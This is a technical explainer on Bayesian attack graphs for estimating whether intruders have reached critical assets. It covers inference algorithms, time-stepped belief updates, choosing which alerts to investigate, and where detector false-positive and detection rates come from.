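*Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013) describes three directions of inference: from cause to effect, from effect to cause, and from one cause to another cause of the same effect. In its example of the third, a visitor to a new acquaintance's house starts to sneeze, and the cause may be a cold or an allergy to a cat. Paw prints on the furniture make a cat more likely and therefore a cold less likely, even though cats don't prevent colds.

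Stolen credentials and control of the build server are also competing explanations for an intruder reaching the weights. Without evidence about the weights, evidence about the build server leaves C at 1.5%. If the team learns for certain that an intruder has reached the weights, C rises to 55% and S to 46%. If it then learns that the intruder controlled the build server, C falls to 3.2%. C stays above 1.5% because the route through the build server works only a quarter of the time, so there is still some reason to suspect that the intruder also had credentials.

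Fallible alerts have the same effect. A traffic alert alone raises the probability of S to 21%. If the laptop and credentials detectors have also alerted, the probability is only 2.9%, because stolen credentials already explain the traffic. This reasoning is sound as long as the detectors are reliable, but a team that investigates only the leading explanation could overlook an intruder on the build server.

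Henrion and Druzdzel prove when this happens. If A and B are initially independent causes of an effect E, and E has occurred, learning that A is true lowers the probability of B exactly when

P(E | both) × P(E | neither) < P(E | A only) × P(E | B only)

Two causes of a node's compromise compete when the probability of compromise with both present, multiplied by the probability with neither, is less than the product of the probabilities with each cause alone. Here, 0.55 × 0 = 0 is less than 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, so the causes compete. The condition holds for any noisy-OR node whose routes can each succeed, but it can fail at an AND node, where the attacker needs both causes.

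For example, suppose an exploit can work only if an attacker tries it and the machine is unpatched. Each condition has a probability of 10%, the exploit succeeds 80% of the time when both hold, and a detector of successful break-ins has the same error rates as the laptop detector. An alert raises the probability that the machine is unpatched from 10% to 20%. If the team then learns that an attacker tried the exploit, this evidence for one cause makes the other more probable, and the probability that the machine is unpatched rises to 59%.

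### The ceiling on indirect evidence

Evidence about the credentials alone cannot raise W above 40.3%, the probability of reaching the weights once the credentials are stolen. An intruder who has stolen them may fail to get into the store or never try. After the laptop and credentials alerts, C is 82.7% and W is 33.4%. A second, independent credentials alert as strong as the first would raise C to 99.3% but W only to 40.0%.

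Evidence further from the weights can raise W less, and evidence about the laptop alone can raise it to 12.4% at most. Even proof that nobody has stolen the credentials lowers W only to 0.5%, because of the build server.

Given a single alert from the traffic detector and no other evidence, the probability of W is 43.7%. That is higher than it would be if we knew for certain that credentials had been stolen, even though the traffic detector misses 30% of cases. An imperfect detector at the store can therefore be more useful than a perfect one a step earlier for finding out whether an intruder has reached the weights.

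### Why a certain alert can change little

In the mail-server example from Muñoz-González and colleagues' 2016 paper, evidence that the mail server is certainly compromised raises the database server's probability of compromise only from 79.9% to 84.8%, because the model had already assigned the mail server a high probability of compromise.

The paper's published figures are enough to estimate how much the alert changes the probability that the mail server is compromised. Patching the flaw between the two servers lowers the database's probability of compromise from 84.8% to 24.2%, which is the chance of reaching it by the remaining route. Under noisy-OR, an attempt to exploit the flaw must therefore succeed with a probability of about 0.8, since 1 − 0.2 × 0.758 = 0.848. For the database's overall prior to be 79.9%, the mail server's probability of compromise must have been between 92% and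 94% before the alert, so the alert removes only the remaining 6% to 8% of doubt.

That expectation depends on the planning model's assumption that an attacker is present. If the prior chance of an attacker were 2%, the same evidence would raise the database's probability of compromise from 1.6% to 84.8%.

The 24.2% applies only to attacks that have not yet happened, because Muñoz-González and colleagues obtain it by setting the flaw's probability of success to zero. Patching the flaw does not remove an intruder who has already used it to reach the database, and it is not evidence that no one has. The probability that someone has already reached the database should therefore stay at 84.8%.

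### Larger graphs

The table of states worked for the running example because the graph is tiny. The number of states doubles with every node, and Muñoz-González and colleagues calculate in their 2015 paper that a full table for 40 nodes would take 8,192 gigabytes of memory. Variable elimination avoids building the full table by removing one node at a time. For each node, it multiplies the tables that mention the node, then adds up the results for the node's two states. For the three readings in the running example, the steps are:

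1. **Remove S.** This leaves the probability of W as 0.403 with stolen credentials and 0.005 without.
2. **Remove F.** With the laptop alert included, C true has a weight of 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.012. C false has a weight of 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0755.
3. **Include the credentials alert.** Multiplying by 0.6 and 0.02 changes the weights to 0.0072 and 0.00151.
4. **Remove C.** W true has a weight of 0.0072 × 0.403 + 0.00151 × 0.005 = 0.00291, and W false has a weight of 0.00580.
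5. **Include the traffic silence.** Multiplying by 0.3 and 0.99 gives 0.00087 and 0.00574. Dividing 0.00087 by their sum gives 13.2%.

The largest table in this calculation has eight entries, one for each combination of S, C and W. The order in which nodes are removed can change the size of the tables but not the answer. In a seven-node example from the 2015 paper, one order needs a table of 16 entries and a better one needs a table of eight. The full table has 128.

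Variable elimination starts again for each node whose probability the analyst wants. The junction tree algorithm avoids this repetition. It groups the nodes into overlapping clusters, joins the clusters into a tree, and passes summed tables along the branches in both directions. It can then calculate the posterior of every node from the stored tables. When a new alert arrives, the tree stays the same and the algorithm only updates the tables. Sensor nodes add almost no computation, because each reading is a pair of numbers that multiply the probabilities of one parent's states.

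On random graphs of 130 nodes with at most two parents each, Muñoz-González and colleagues found that a junction tree took less than a second and variable elimination took almost 1,000 seconds. Some of this gap arose because they removed the nodes in random order for variable elimination but used a good ordering rule for the junction tree. Both methods slow down sharply in densely connected graphs, because the largest table doubles in size with each node it includes. In the 2016 experiments, memory limited the junction tree to 120 nodes when each node had up to three parents and to 80 when each had up to four.

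For larger graphs, the 2016 paper uses loopy belief propagation, which approximates the probabilities by passing similar tables around the original graph, loops included. It handles thousands of nodes, and in tests on 40-node graphs its typical error was mostly below 3 percentage points. In the mail-server network, it gives the database a prior of 80.5% instead of the exact 79.9%. This is accurate enough to rank weak points in a network where the probabilities are high. But an error of 3 percentage points would be larger than the 1.1% prior for the weights, so an exact method is better for rare events wherever the graph allows it.

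## How the estimate is updated as alerts keep arriving

The calculations so far cover a single week, with one reading from each detector. Over a longer period, the network changes between readings because intruders take over more machines and defenders reinstall some of them. If a team kept adding new readings to the same static graph, its estimates would soon be wrong.

Suppose the laptop detector checks every week whether an intruder controls a laptop, makes its errors independently from week to week, and stays silent for ten weeks. In the static graph, each silence multiplies the odds of F by 0.21, so the probability falls to about one in 110 million. If the detector then alerts in week eleven, the probability rises only to about one in 7 million, and the team would ignore the alert. But an intruder has a fresh 5% chance of taking over a laptop every week, and ten quiet weeks are no evidence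 about a takeover in the eleventh. If the calculation allows for this, the probability after the alert is 52%.

Starting again from the 5% prior each week doesn't work either, because an intruder who compromised the laptop last week probably still has access. If the team reinstalls the laptop, the static graph can't record that, so last month's alerts keep raising the estimate for a machine that is now clean.

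### Predict, then correct

The usual remedy is a hidden Markov model, which describes something that changes in steps and that nobody can observe directly. Here the hidden state is the complete list of footholds the intruder has. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state, and the probability of each alert depends only on the state when the detector takes its reading. The analyst keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and updates it at each time step in two stages:

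1. **Predict.** Multiply the belief by the transition matrix, a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step.
2. **Correct.** Multiply the probability of each state by the probability of the new readings in that state, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1.

In symbols, for each state j:

predicted(j) = Σᵢ belief(i) × P(i → j)

new belief(j) = predicted(j) × P(readings | j) / Σₖ predicted(k) × P(readings | k)

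The new first stage prevents old evidence from having too much weight. The second stage is the same Bayesian update as before.

If the model is right, the belief already contains everything the old alerts reveal about the current state. Miehling, Rasouli and Teneketzis (2019), in *Control-Theoretic Approaches to Cyber-Security*, explain that a defender who acts on the belief alone can then do as well as one who consults the full history. The analyst needs to store old alerts only in case the model is wrong. For example, if the team later discovers that a detector had been misconfigured for a month, it needs the old readings to redo the calculation.

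Patches and reinstallations both take effect at the prediction stage. A patch sets the probability of a future step to zero but doesn't change the current belief, so the model still accounts for an intruder who has already used the flaw. A reinstallation does change the current belief, by moving probability from "compromised" to "clean".

### Two weeks on a two-node graph

Take only the laptop and the cluster credentials from the running example, and assume that the intruder must hold a laptop at the start of a week to steal credentials during it. The chance of a laptop takeover is 0.05 a week and the chance of theft is 0.3 a week. Without any reinstallation, the transition matrix is:

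| State at the start of the week | To neither | To laptop only | To credentials only | To both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Laptop only | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Credentials only | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network starts clean. Only the laptop detector alerts in week 1, and only the credentials detector alerts in week 2. The table leaves out the state "credentials only", which the intruder can't reach unless the team reinstalls the laptop.

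| | Neither | Laptop only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, predicted | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Probability of the week 1 readings | 0.049 | 0.784 | 0.320 |
| Week 1, corrected | 54.3% | 45.7% | 0% |
| Week 2, predicted | 51.6% | 34.7% | 13.7% |
| Probability of the week 2 readings | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.120 |
| Week 2, corrected | 35.4% | 5.0% | 59.5% |

After week 2, the probability that the intruder has the credentials is 59.5%. The probability that the intruder controls the laptop is 64.6%, up from 45.7%, because the credentials alert that week raises it more than the lack of a laptop alert lowers it.

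Putting all four readings into the static graph would give a probability of only 36.7% that the credentials were stolen. The static graph treats the lack of an alert from the credentials detector in week 1 as evidence against a theft that may not have happened until week 2, and it includes only one week's chance of a break-in.

The second week's readings also change the estimate for the first week. Working backwards through the same table raises the probability that the intruder already held the laptop in week 1 from 45.7% to 64.2%. An investigator who wants to know when a break-in began needs this backward calculation, because the belief describes only the present.

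Suppose the team reinstalls the laptop at the end of week 3, and reinstallation fails to remove an intruder one time in five. Before the team takes that week's readings into account, the probability for the laptop falls from 64.6% to 13.3%. The probability for the credentials rises slightly, to 61.0%, because an intruder who had only the laptop may have stolen them just before losing access to it. The team would also have to revoke the credentials, because reinstalling a machine doesn't invalidate a password stolen from it.

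### A ten-node network

Kazeminajafabadi and colleagues apply this method to a Bayesian attack graph with ten nodes, which has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Attacks move quickly in their model, because outside attacks on three of the nodes succeed with probability 0.6 to 0.7 at every step, and attacks along the links between machines succeed with probability 0.35 to 0.7. The defender checks two, four, six or eight randomly chosen nodes per step. A check misses a compromised node 20% of the time, and reinstallation fails 20% of the time.

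The defender starts with no information and treats every state as equally likely. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimate's accuracy improves for six or seven steps and then levels off, at a higher level when the defender checks more nodes. It also levels off higher when no nodes are reinstalled than when the defender reinstalls two random nodes per step. This is because, without reinstallation, almost every node soon becomes compromised and stays so, which makes the network's state easy to estimate. The error is greatest when a reinstallation has about an even chance of working, because the defender then learns least from doing it.

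Finally, the method labels each node compromised if its probability of compromise exceeds 50% and clean otherwise. Kazeminajafabadi and colleagues prove that this rule minimises the expected number of wrong labels. But it treats a missed intruder and a false alarm as equally bad, which is rarely true of an important target. In the running example, the probability that the intruder had reached the weights rose to 33.4% after the laptop and credentials alerts, so the rule would label the weight store clean.

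The bigger difficulty is the amount of computation. With n nodes there are 2ⁿ states, so the transition matrix has 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 2²ⁿ entries, and each extra node multiplies the work by four. The matrix has about a million entries for ten nodes and about a trillion for twenty.

### Acting on the belief

Defenders keep a running belief mainly to decide what to do while an attack is under way. *A POMDP Approach to the Dynamic Defense of Large-Scale Cyber Networks* (Miehling, Rasouli and Teneketzis, 2018) presents an early and influential model for this purpose. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a hidden Markov model in which someone also chooses actions that affect the next state and have costs. Before then, defenders had mostly used attack graphs for planning, for example to find the smallest set of flaws whose repair would block the most paths.

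In this model, the state is the set of capabilities the attacker has gained, and each attempted exploit may trigger alerts. The defender can block exploits, for instance by closing a connection between two machines, but this also disrupts legitimate users. As Miehling and colleagues describe it, the defender draws possible states from the current belief, simulates how the attack might continue from each under different responses, and picks the response with the lowest expected loss. Computing the best response to every possible belief in advance would be impossible for a realistic network.

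Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to supply the attacker's probabilities, which is the model's weak point. Attacks are targeted and seldom repeated, so there is little data to learn from. The researchers argue that the model can still help find bottlenecks in the graph, since these depend little on the exact numbers. That is plausible for choosing where to put defences, but finding bottlenecks doesn't help a team that needs to know whether the probability of a break-in is 5% or 50%.

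Miehling and colleagues also consider tracking only which states are possible, without probabilities, and preparing for the worst of them. When detectors can both miss attacks and raise false alarms, this is close to useless for judging whether a break-in has happened, because every state remains possible after any reading. They also warn that an attacker could provoke a defender using this approach into shutting down its own network.

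### Larger networks

The number of states is often much smaller than 2ⁿ. Kim and Dán use a graph with 12 conditions, each true or false, which gives 4,096 combinations. Only 87 of these can occur, because the attacker must meet earlier conditions before later ones. This reduction depends on attackers never losing a foothold. If the defenders reinstall machines, some of the excluded combinations become possible again, as "credentials only" did in the two-node graph.

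Kim and Dán reduce the work further by carrying forward only the most likely states at each step. On a graph of attacks against internet routers, with 6.6 times as many states as the first graph, leaving out the least probable 1% of the belief cuts computing time by 85%. If the analyst never makes mistakes, this increases the error in the belief by 3% or 11%, depending on how the defender selects alerts to check. Leaving out 5% saves little more time and increases the error by 26% or 33%.

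This shortcut is dangerous when the team's main concern is a rare event. After a week in which all three detectors in the running example raise no alerts, the states in which an intruder has reached the weights have a combined probability of 0.17%. A 1% cut would delete all of them. They could reappear if the model predicted a new break-in, but the estimate would no longer account for the possibility that an intruder was already there. A team using this method should exempt the states that involve its most important assets.

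*ADAPTD* instead splits the belief among subnetworks separated by firewalls. Each subnetwork tracks the attacker through three stages (getting in, looking around and moving on) using only its own alerts. The only information it passes to its downstream neighbours is its probability that the attacker is at the moving-on stage. If that probability is 40%, and a move succeeds 3% of the time in any five-minute step, the neighbour uses 0.4 × 0.03 = 1.2% as the chance that the attacker enters it next. Each subnetwork repeats the calculation for every place where the attack could have started.

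The defender in *ADAPTD* can block traffic out of a suspicious subnetwork or evict the attacker by reinstalling every computer. The simulations have five subnetworks and 200 runs. An attack costs an average of 546 units with the divided belief and 523 with a central one that uses every alert, but the difference is within the margin of error. If the defender can't block traffic, the averages rise to 596 and 535. The gap is wider because, with the divided belief, evidence has to build up from nothing each time the attacker enters a new subnetwork.

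The divided belief also causes fewer unnecessary evictions. When there is no attack, the defender reinstalls the whole network in 5.5% of runs with the divided belief and 22% with the central belief. But a run lasts only 1,000 five-minute steps, or about three and a half days. At a constant rate, the defender would needlessly reinstall the whole network about every two months with the divided belief and every two weeks with the central one. A real network might do better, because the simulated alerts are extremely noisy, with a 10% to 60% probability of a false alert of each type in every five-minute step.

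### An investigation is another measurement

In most security teams, an analyst checks the logs behind an alert before the team acts on it. The analyst either confirms that an attack caused the alert or clears it as a false alarm. Kim and Dán treat the analyst as a second detector, who reaches the wrong conclusion with probability ω.

The earlier example of an alert with several possible causes shows how much this adds. The alert has a false-alert probability of 0.3, and exploit A triggers it with probability 0.6. Suppose A is the only exploit the attacker might be trying. In periods when the attacker tries A, the alert appears 72% of the time. The exploit triggers it in 60% of these periods, and in another 12% the detector misses the exploit but a false alert occurs. An analyst with a 5% error rate then confirms the alert in 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.05 = 57.6% of these periods. The other figures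 are calculated in the same way.

| What the team observes | Probability if the attacker tries A | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, not investigated | 0.720 | 0.300 | 2.4 |
| Alert, confirmed | 0.576 | 0.015 | 38.4 |
| Alert, cleared | 0.144 | 0.285 | 0.51 |
| No alert | 0.280 | 0.700 | 0.40 |

A raw alert is weak evidence, but confirmation by the analyst makes it strong. If the attacker had a 20% chance of trying A, the alert alone would raise that probability to 37.5%, and confirmation would raise it to 90.6%. A cleared alert would lower it from 20% to 11.2%, almost as low as if the detector had raised no alert. If the analyst never made mistakes, a cleared alert would have exactly the same effect as no alert. Even then, clearing the alert would not prove that the attacker had done nothing, because the detector could have missed the exploit.

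At the other extreme, an analyst who is wrong half the time adds no information. When the error rate is between these limits, a mistaken confirmation does not push the probability of compromise to 1.

Kim and Dán let the defender check only current alerts. Kim, Dán and Zhu, in *Human-in-the-loop Cyber Intrusion Detection Using Active Learning*, also let the defender check old alerts, and check the same alert more than once. In their simulations of a denial-of-service attack, choosing alerts this way detects the attack up to 79% sooner than a fixed ranking does, at the same rate of false detections. Checking an alert twice helps only if the second check could give a different result. If the analyst was wrong because the logs didn't record what happened, they will probably reach the same conclusion when they look at the same logs again.

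Kim and colleagues' update also doesn't quite follow Bayes' rule. When a perfect analyst clears an alert, they double its false-alert probability and halve the probability that the attack triggered it. Bayes' rule would reduce the likelihood ratio for the alert in the table from 2.4 to 0.4, but their update would reduce it only to 1.2, so the cleared alert would still count slightly in favour of an attack.

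### Choosing which alert to check

Investigating an alert takes an analyst's time, so the defender has to choose which alerts to check. Choosing the type with the lowest false-alert rate ignores where the attacker is likely to be. A reliable alert about a step that the attacker couldn't yet take, or took long ago, reveals little about the current state. Even so, Kim and Dán cite research showing that analysts tend to prefer alerts they consider reliable.

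Kim and Dán propose two rules that use the belief. One aims to reduce its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all states are equally likely and zero when one state is certain. For a yes-or-no question, a probability of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit and a probability of 2% has only 0.14 bits, so settling the first removes much more uncertainty. For each alert, the rule calculates what the belief would be after each of the two possible outcomes of an investigation. It then scores the alert by the combined entropy of the state, the type of attacker and the outcome of the investigation. This score is used in place of the expected reduction in uncertainty, and the two won't always rank the alerts in the same order.

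The other rule picks the most ambiguous alert. For each alert, it divides the probability that an attack would trigger it, given the belief and the other alerts, by the alert's false-alert probability. The rule picks the alert whose ratio is closest to 1, because at 1 an attack and a false alert are equally good explanations. It doesn't work out how each outcome would change the belief, so it needs less computation but can choose an ambiguous alert that is unimportant.

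In Kim and Dán's illustration, an attacker has to complete four steps in order. The defender believes there is a 32% chance that the attacker has completed only the first step and a 68% chance that the attacker has completed two. The alerts for steps two and three are both active. The alert for step three has the higher ambiguity ratio (1.13 versus 0.53) and the higher entropy score (2.46 versus 2.13), so the rules based on these measures both select it. The rule based on false-alert rates would select the alert for step two, which the attacker has probably already completed.

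### How well the choice works

Kim and Dán tested these rules on the graph with 87 states. It has eight types of alert, with false-alert probabilities from 0.25 to 0.4, so the defender sees 2.4 false alerts per step on average. Each run lasted 50 steps, and the results are averages of 100 runs. The error in the belief is the average squared difference between the probability of each condition and its true value, which is 1 or 0.

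When nobody investigates, the error rises throughout the run. The filter receives plenty of alerts, but they are too noisy for it to keep track of the attacker. Checking every alert gives the lowest error. The table shows how much of the gap between these two errors each rule closes by the end of the run when the defender checks one alert per step.

| How the defender chooses the alert | Analyst never wrong | Analyst wrong 5% of the time |
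|---|---|---|
| Most ambiguous | 90% | 89% |
| Highest entropy score | 93% | 80% |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 92% | 66% |
| Lowest false-alert rate | 60% | 44% |
| At random | 59% | 35% |

When the analyst makes no mistakes, choosing the most reliable type of alert is hardly better than choosing at random. The policy trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, does as well as the two new rules in that case, but worse when the analyst makes mistakes. Kim and Dán suggest that these mistakes made the rewards too erratic for the training to find a good policy.

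The two new rules clearly beat the fixed one, but the results don't show which of the two is better. For what appears to be the same setup, with a 5% analyst error, Kim and Dán also report figures of 83% for the ambiguity rule and 79% for the entropy rule. With a 10% error, the entropy rule is ahead, at 98.5% to 88%. They recommend the ambiguity rule when analysts make mistakes. It needs less computation, which is a good reason to prefer it, but its advantage in accuracy is uncertain.

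In another test, Kim and Dán raised every false-alert probability by 0.2, which produced an average of four false alerts per step. Under the new rules, checking two alerts per step worked as well as checking all of them. Under the rule based on false-alert rates, the defender had to check five alerts per step with a perfect analyst and six with one who was wrong 5% of the time. Among pairs of analysts with the same combined error rate, the belief was most accurate when one analyst was much better than the other, because the better one could take the most informative alert.

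In all these tests, the filter used the true probabilities of the simulated attacks and alerts, which no real team has. Kim and Dán leave the effect of wrong estimates to future work. *Adaptive Cyber Defense Against Multi-Stage Attacks Using Learning-Based POMDP* (Hu, Zhu and Liu, 2020) drops part of this assumption by having the defender learn the transition probabilities during the attack. The defender never sees the true states, so it counts transitions between the states it considers most likely, and errors in its belief can carry over into the probabilities it learns. In simulations, the method did better than the weak baseline of choosing defences at random.

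## Where false-positive and false-negative rates come from

The error rates in the running example are invented, but a team with an actual network has to find its real rates. The team can seldom put published figures directly into a sensor's table, because most use a different unit or measure something else.

### From events to time windows

A sensor node needs the probability of an alert within a window, such as a week. Tests of detectors often report false alarms per event instead, where an event may be a log entry or a network connection. If a detector raises a false alarm on a fraction f of harmless events, independently each time, then for n events

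P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the false-positive rate per event, f, is 1 in 100,000 and the network produces a million events a day. The detector then averages ten false alarms a day, and the probability of at least one on a given day is 99.995%. An alert on any one day is therefore almost no evidence of an intrusion, because nearly every day has a false alarm.

Mixing per-event and per-day rates can make the presence of an alert on a given day look like proof of an intrusion when it is almost no evidence. Suppose a detector checks a million events a day, catches 70% of intrusions, and has a false-positive rate of 0.00001 per event. Suppose also that an intrusion occurs on 1% of days. Dividing 0.7 by 0.00001 gives a likelihood ratio of 70,000, which would raise the probability of an intrusion that day from 1% to 99.9%. But false positives trigger at least one alert on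 almost every day, so the per-day ratio is almost exactly 1 and the probability stays at 1%. The ratio of 70,000 is correct for a single event, but it must be combined with the prior for a single event. If each intrusion shows up in one event, that prior is 1 in 100 million, and the probability that an alert is real is only 0.07%.

The weekly rates in the running example look demanding when converted to rates per event. At a million events a day, a false-positive rate of 0.01 per week allows the traffic detector about one false alarm per 700 million events. A team can get closer to such a rate by redefining an alert in the sensor node, for example as an alarm that an analyst has confirmed or as an unusual number of alarms from one machine.

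The formula fails when false alarms come in bursts. If a faulty program sets off 1,000 false alarms on one day in a hundred and none on the other days, the rate per event is still 1 in 100,000, but the false-positive rate per day is 1%, not the 99.995% the formula gives. Real alerts do cluster. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), studied network alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. A machine there had on average 0.14 alerts in a four-hour window, with a standard deviation of 12.65. If alerts had arrived independently at that average rate, the standard deviation would have been about 0.37. Counting how many clean windows contain an alert is therefore safer than converting a rate per event.

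### Why most alarms can be false

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two attempted intrusions occur each day and affect ten records each, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000. Bayes' rule then gives the share of alarms that are real:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
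|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing 30% of intrusions hardly changes the share of alarms that are false, but a hundredfold increase in the false-alarm rate makes almost every alarm false. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector more than the ability to recognise attacks.

These rates apply to events of ten records each. The site has 100,000 such events a day, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm a day on average. About 63% of clean days would have at least one. Axelsson admits to having "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten records, and suggests that different detectors and different kinds of intrusion need different units.

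The two intrusions a day are also only attempts. Successful intrusions are much rarer, and NCSA recorded 11 in about four years. At that base rate, if a detector caught every successful intrusion but also raised one false alarm a day, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

### The share of alerts that are false

The share of alerts that are false depends on the base rate as well as the detector, so it can't go into a sensor's table. In the running example, an intruder takes over a laptop in 5% of weeks, and 54% of the laptop detector's alerts are false. If takeovers happened in 0.5% of weeks, 93% of the same detector's alerts would be false, although its false-positive rate would still be 5%.

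If the team entered 0.54 as the false-positive rate, an alert would raise the probability of a takeover from 5% to only 7%, instead of 46%. The calculation would count the rarity of takeovers twice, once in the prior and once in the sensor's table. To recover the correct rate, the team also needs to know how many windows had alerts and how many were clean:

false-positive rate = share of alerts that are false × share of windows with an alert ÷ share of windows that are clean

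For the laptop detector, this is 0.543 × 0.0875 ÷ 0.95 = 0.05.

A detector can have a low false-positive rate even when most of its alarms are false. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) audited detectors that look for attacks in records of how processes, files and network connections interact. One of them, ThreaTrace, scored 357,173 items in a test and raised 994 alarms, of which only seven were on items labelled as part of the attack. It raised a false alarm on about 0.3% of harmless items, but more than 99% of its alarms were false. Under ThreaTrace's own scoring, 94% of detections are correct, because that method counts attack items near an alarm as detected and ignores false alarms near an attack item.

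Authors also use "false-positive rate" to mean different things. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines it as the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly judge to be malicious, so it measures the analysts' errors. In *StealthCup*, Kern, Steffan and colleagues (2025) use it for the share of all alerts that are harmless. They ran a competition in which teams of security testers attacked identical copies of a network. For Wazuh, a free detector, this share was about 95% against two of the teams and 68% against a third. The software was the same each time, so the difference probably reflects how many alerts each team set off.

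### What security teams see

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres (the teams that monitor an organisation's alerts) and interviewed 21 people at seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms and two disagreed. Five agreed that their tools often miss attacks, six disagreed and nine were neutral.

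The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' study is one interviewee's estimate. The study found that most supposed false positives are "benign triggers", correct alerts with an innocent explanation. For example, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that the company knowingly uses. Other alarms are mistakes. One retailer's sales of a "drop table" kept setting off a rule for database attacks, because the same words are a command to delete data. The study explains why analysts distrust alarms, but it cannot establish an error rate from the opinions of a few dozen people.

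Yang and colleagues had access to the alerts themselves, 115 million of them from 2018 to 2022. For the last 20 months of that period, they sorted 14.4 million alerts by cause:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

An alert counted as a failed attempt only if an automatic system had blocked it on strong evidence, and as a benign trigger only if NCSA's analysts could point to a clear explanation, so both shares are minimums. For a sensor node meant to detect an attacker's control of a machine, failed attempts are false positives, as benign triggers are.

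The 0.01% consists of 1,114 alerts from three incidents. In one, an intruder used a hacked database server to scan and attack other machines, and that server produced 1,101 of the alerts. The other two incidents produced 12 and one. If the intruder had not scanned and attacked other machines, the share would have been nearly a hundred times smaller. Counting alerts gives most weight to the noisiest attacks, which are also the easiest to detect.

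A much higher share of the alerts from more recent detectors are real. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) evaluates an AI agent that looks for missed threats in security incidents. Customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80% correct. They judged 73% correct for alerts about an intruder's first entry and 81% for alerts about later activity, which usually leaves more evidence. However, customers graded few of the alerts, and real attacks are probably far more common in incidents already under investigation than in ordinary traffic.

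*ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents inside a company. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be real threats and 49% to be false. The remaining 17% were accurate but harmless, mostly because the company's own security testers had set them off. Many of the false alerts were long, complicated sessions that the system flagged as a precaution.

Neither result gives a false-positive rate, because calculating one also requires the number of clean windows without an alert. A team also cannot simply borrow another organisation's figures. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports that security teams receive between a few hundred and well over ten thousand alerts a day, and that no standard benchmark exists.

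### Ways of setting the rates

Modelo-Howard, Bagchi and Lebanon (2011), in *Approximation Algorithms for Determining Placement of Intrusion Detectors*, say the probabilities in a Bayesian attack graph can come from recorded data, tests of individual components or an administrator's judgement. A new system has no logs, so they set the initial probabilities without logs and recalculate them once the system has run for a while.

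**Expert judgement** is always available. Xie and colleagues use six named levels for the success of attacks that don't exploit a software flaw: certain (100%), probable (85%), expected (75%), unlikely (25%), improbable (15%) and impossible (0%). They doubt that a person can tell 75% from 80%. Such a scale may be good enough for a true-positive rate, but it is too coarse for a false-positive rate because it has nothing between 0% and 15%. An alert from a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% is ten times as strong as evidence as one from a detector with a rate of 1%. They set their sensors' false-positive rates separately, at 5% and 15%.

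**Labelled past alerts** are the best source for false-positive rates because they come from the network in question, but the labels contain mistakes. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), experienced analysts under time pressure typically recognise 85% to 90% of real alerts and correctly reject 70% to 80% of false ones. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 alerts are real. At the midpoints of those ranges, analysts would label about 2,560 alerts as real, so 26% of alerts would appear to be real instead of 1%. A false-positive rate calculated from these labels would be a quarter too low.

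Many alerts also have no history. *SherAgent* (2026) examined 596 alerts from December 2025 and found that more than half were the first of their kind. Older records go out of date because detection rules, alerts and incidents change over time, as *From Production SIEM to Reusable Cybersecurity Artifacts* (2026) notes. Rules change partly because analysts add exceptions to silence recurring false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that these exceptions accumulate and persist. Each exception lowers the false-positive rate but may also hide a real attack, which the alert records would not show.

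Researchers can estimate true-positive rates from **red-team exercises**, because the testers know which attacks they carried out. Before the StealthCup competition, Kern and colleagues ran the planned attacks themselves, and two free detectors with specially written rules caught all of them. In the competition, 52 people in 12 teams lost points for every alert they caused. Of the 32 attack techniques they used, 11 triggered no alert from any of the seven detector configurations. The combined detection rate was therefore 66% against skilled people trying to avoid notice, compared with 100% for the planned attacks.

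The 66% detection rate is per technique, and an intruder uses several. If an intrusion took five steps and each had an independent 66% chance of detection, the detectors would catch at least one step in 99.5% of intrusions. The real rate is higher or lower depending on whether intruders can choose steps that nobody detects. The competitors could do so more easily than most, because they saw the alerts almost immediately and could change their approach. The exercise is less useful for estimating false-positive rates, since the test network had hardly any ordinary users.

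**Vendor tests and research benchmarks** tend to overstate how well detectors perform. Kern and colleagues criticise the best-known industry tests, run by the non-profit MITRE, for publishing the attack steps, which lets vendors tune their products in advance. Axelsson describes a similar problem in tests for DARPA, a US defence research agency, in the late 1990s. Detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks. False alarms did not increase, but Axelsson suspected that this was because the testers had changed the attacks but not the harmless background traffic.

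Research software can have the same weakness. Moon and colleagues found that four of the nine published detectors they inspected used the test data's labels to choose a model or an alarm threshold. Removing one such step from two of these detectors lowered their performance scores by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

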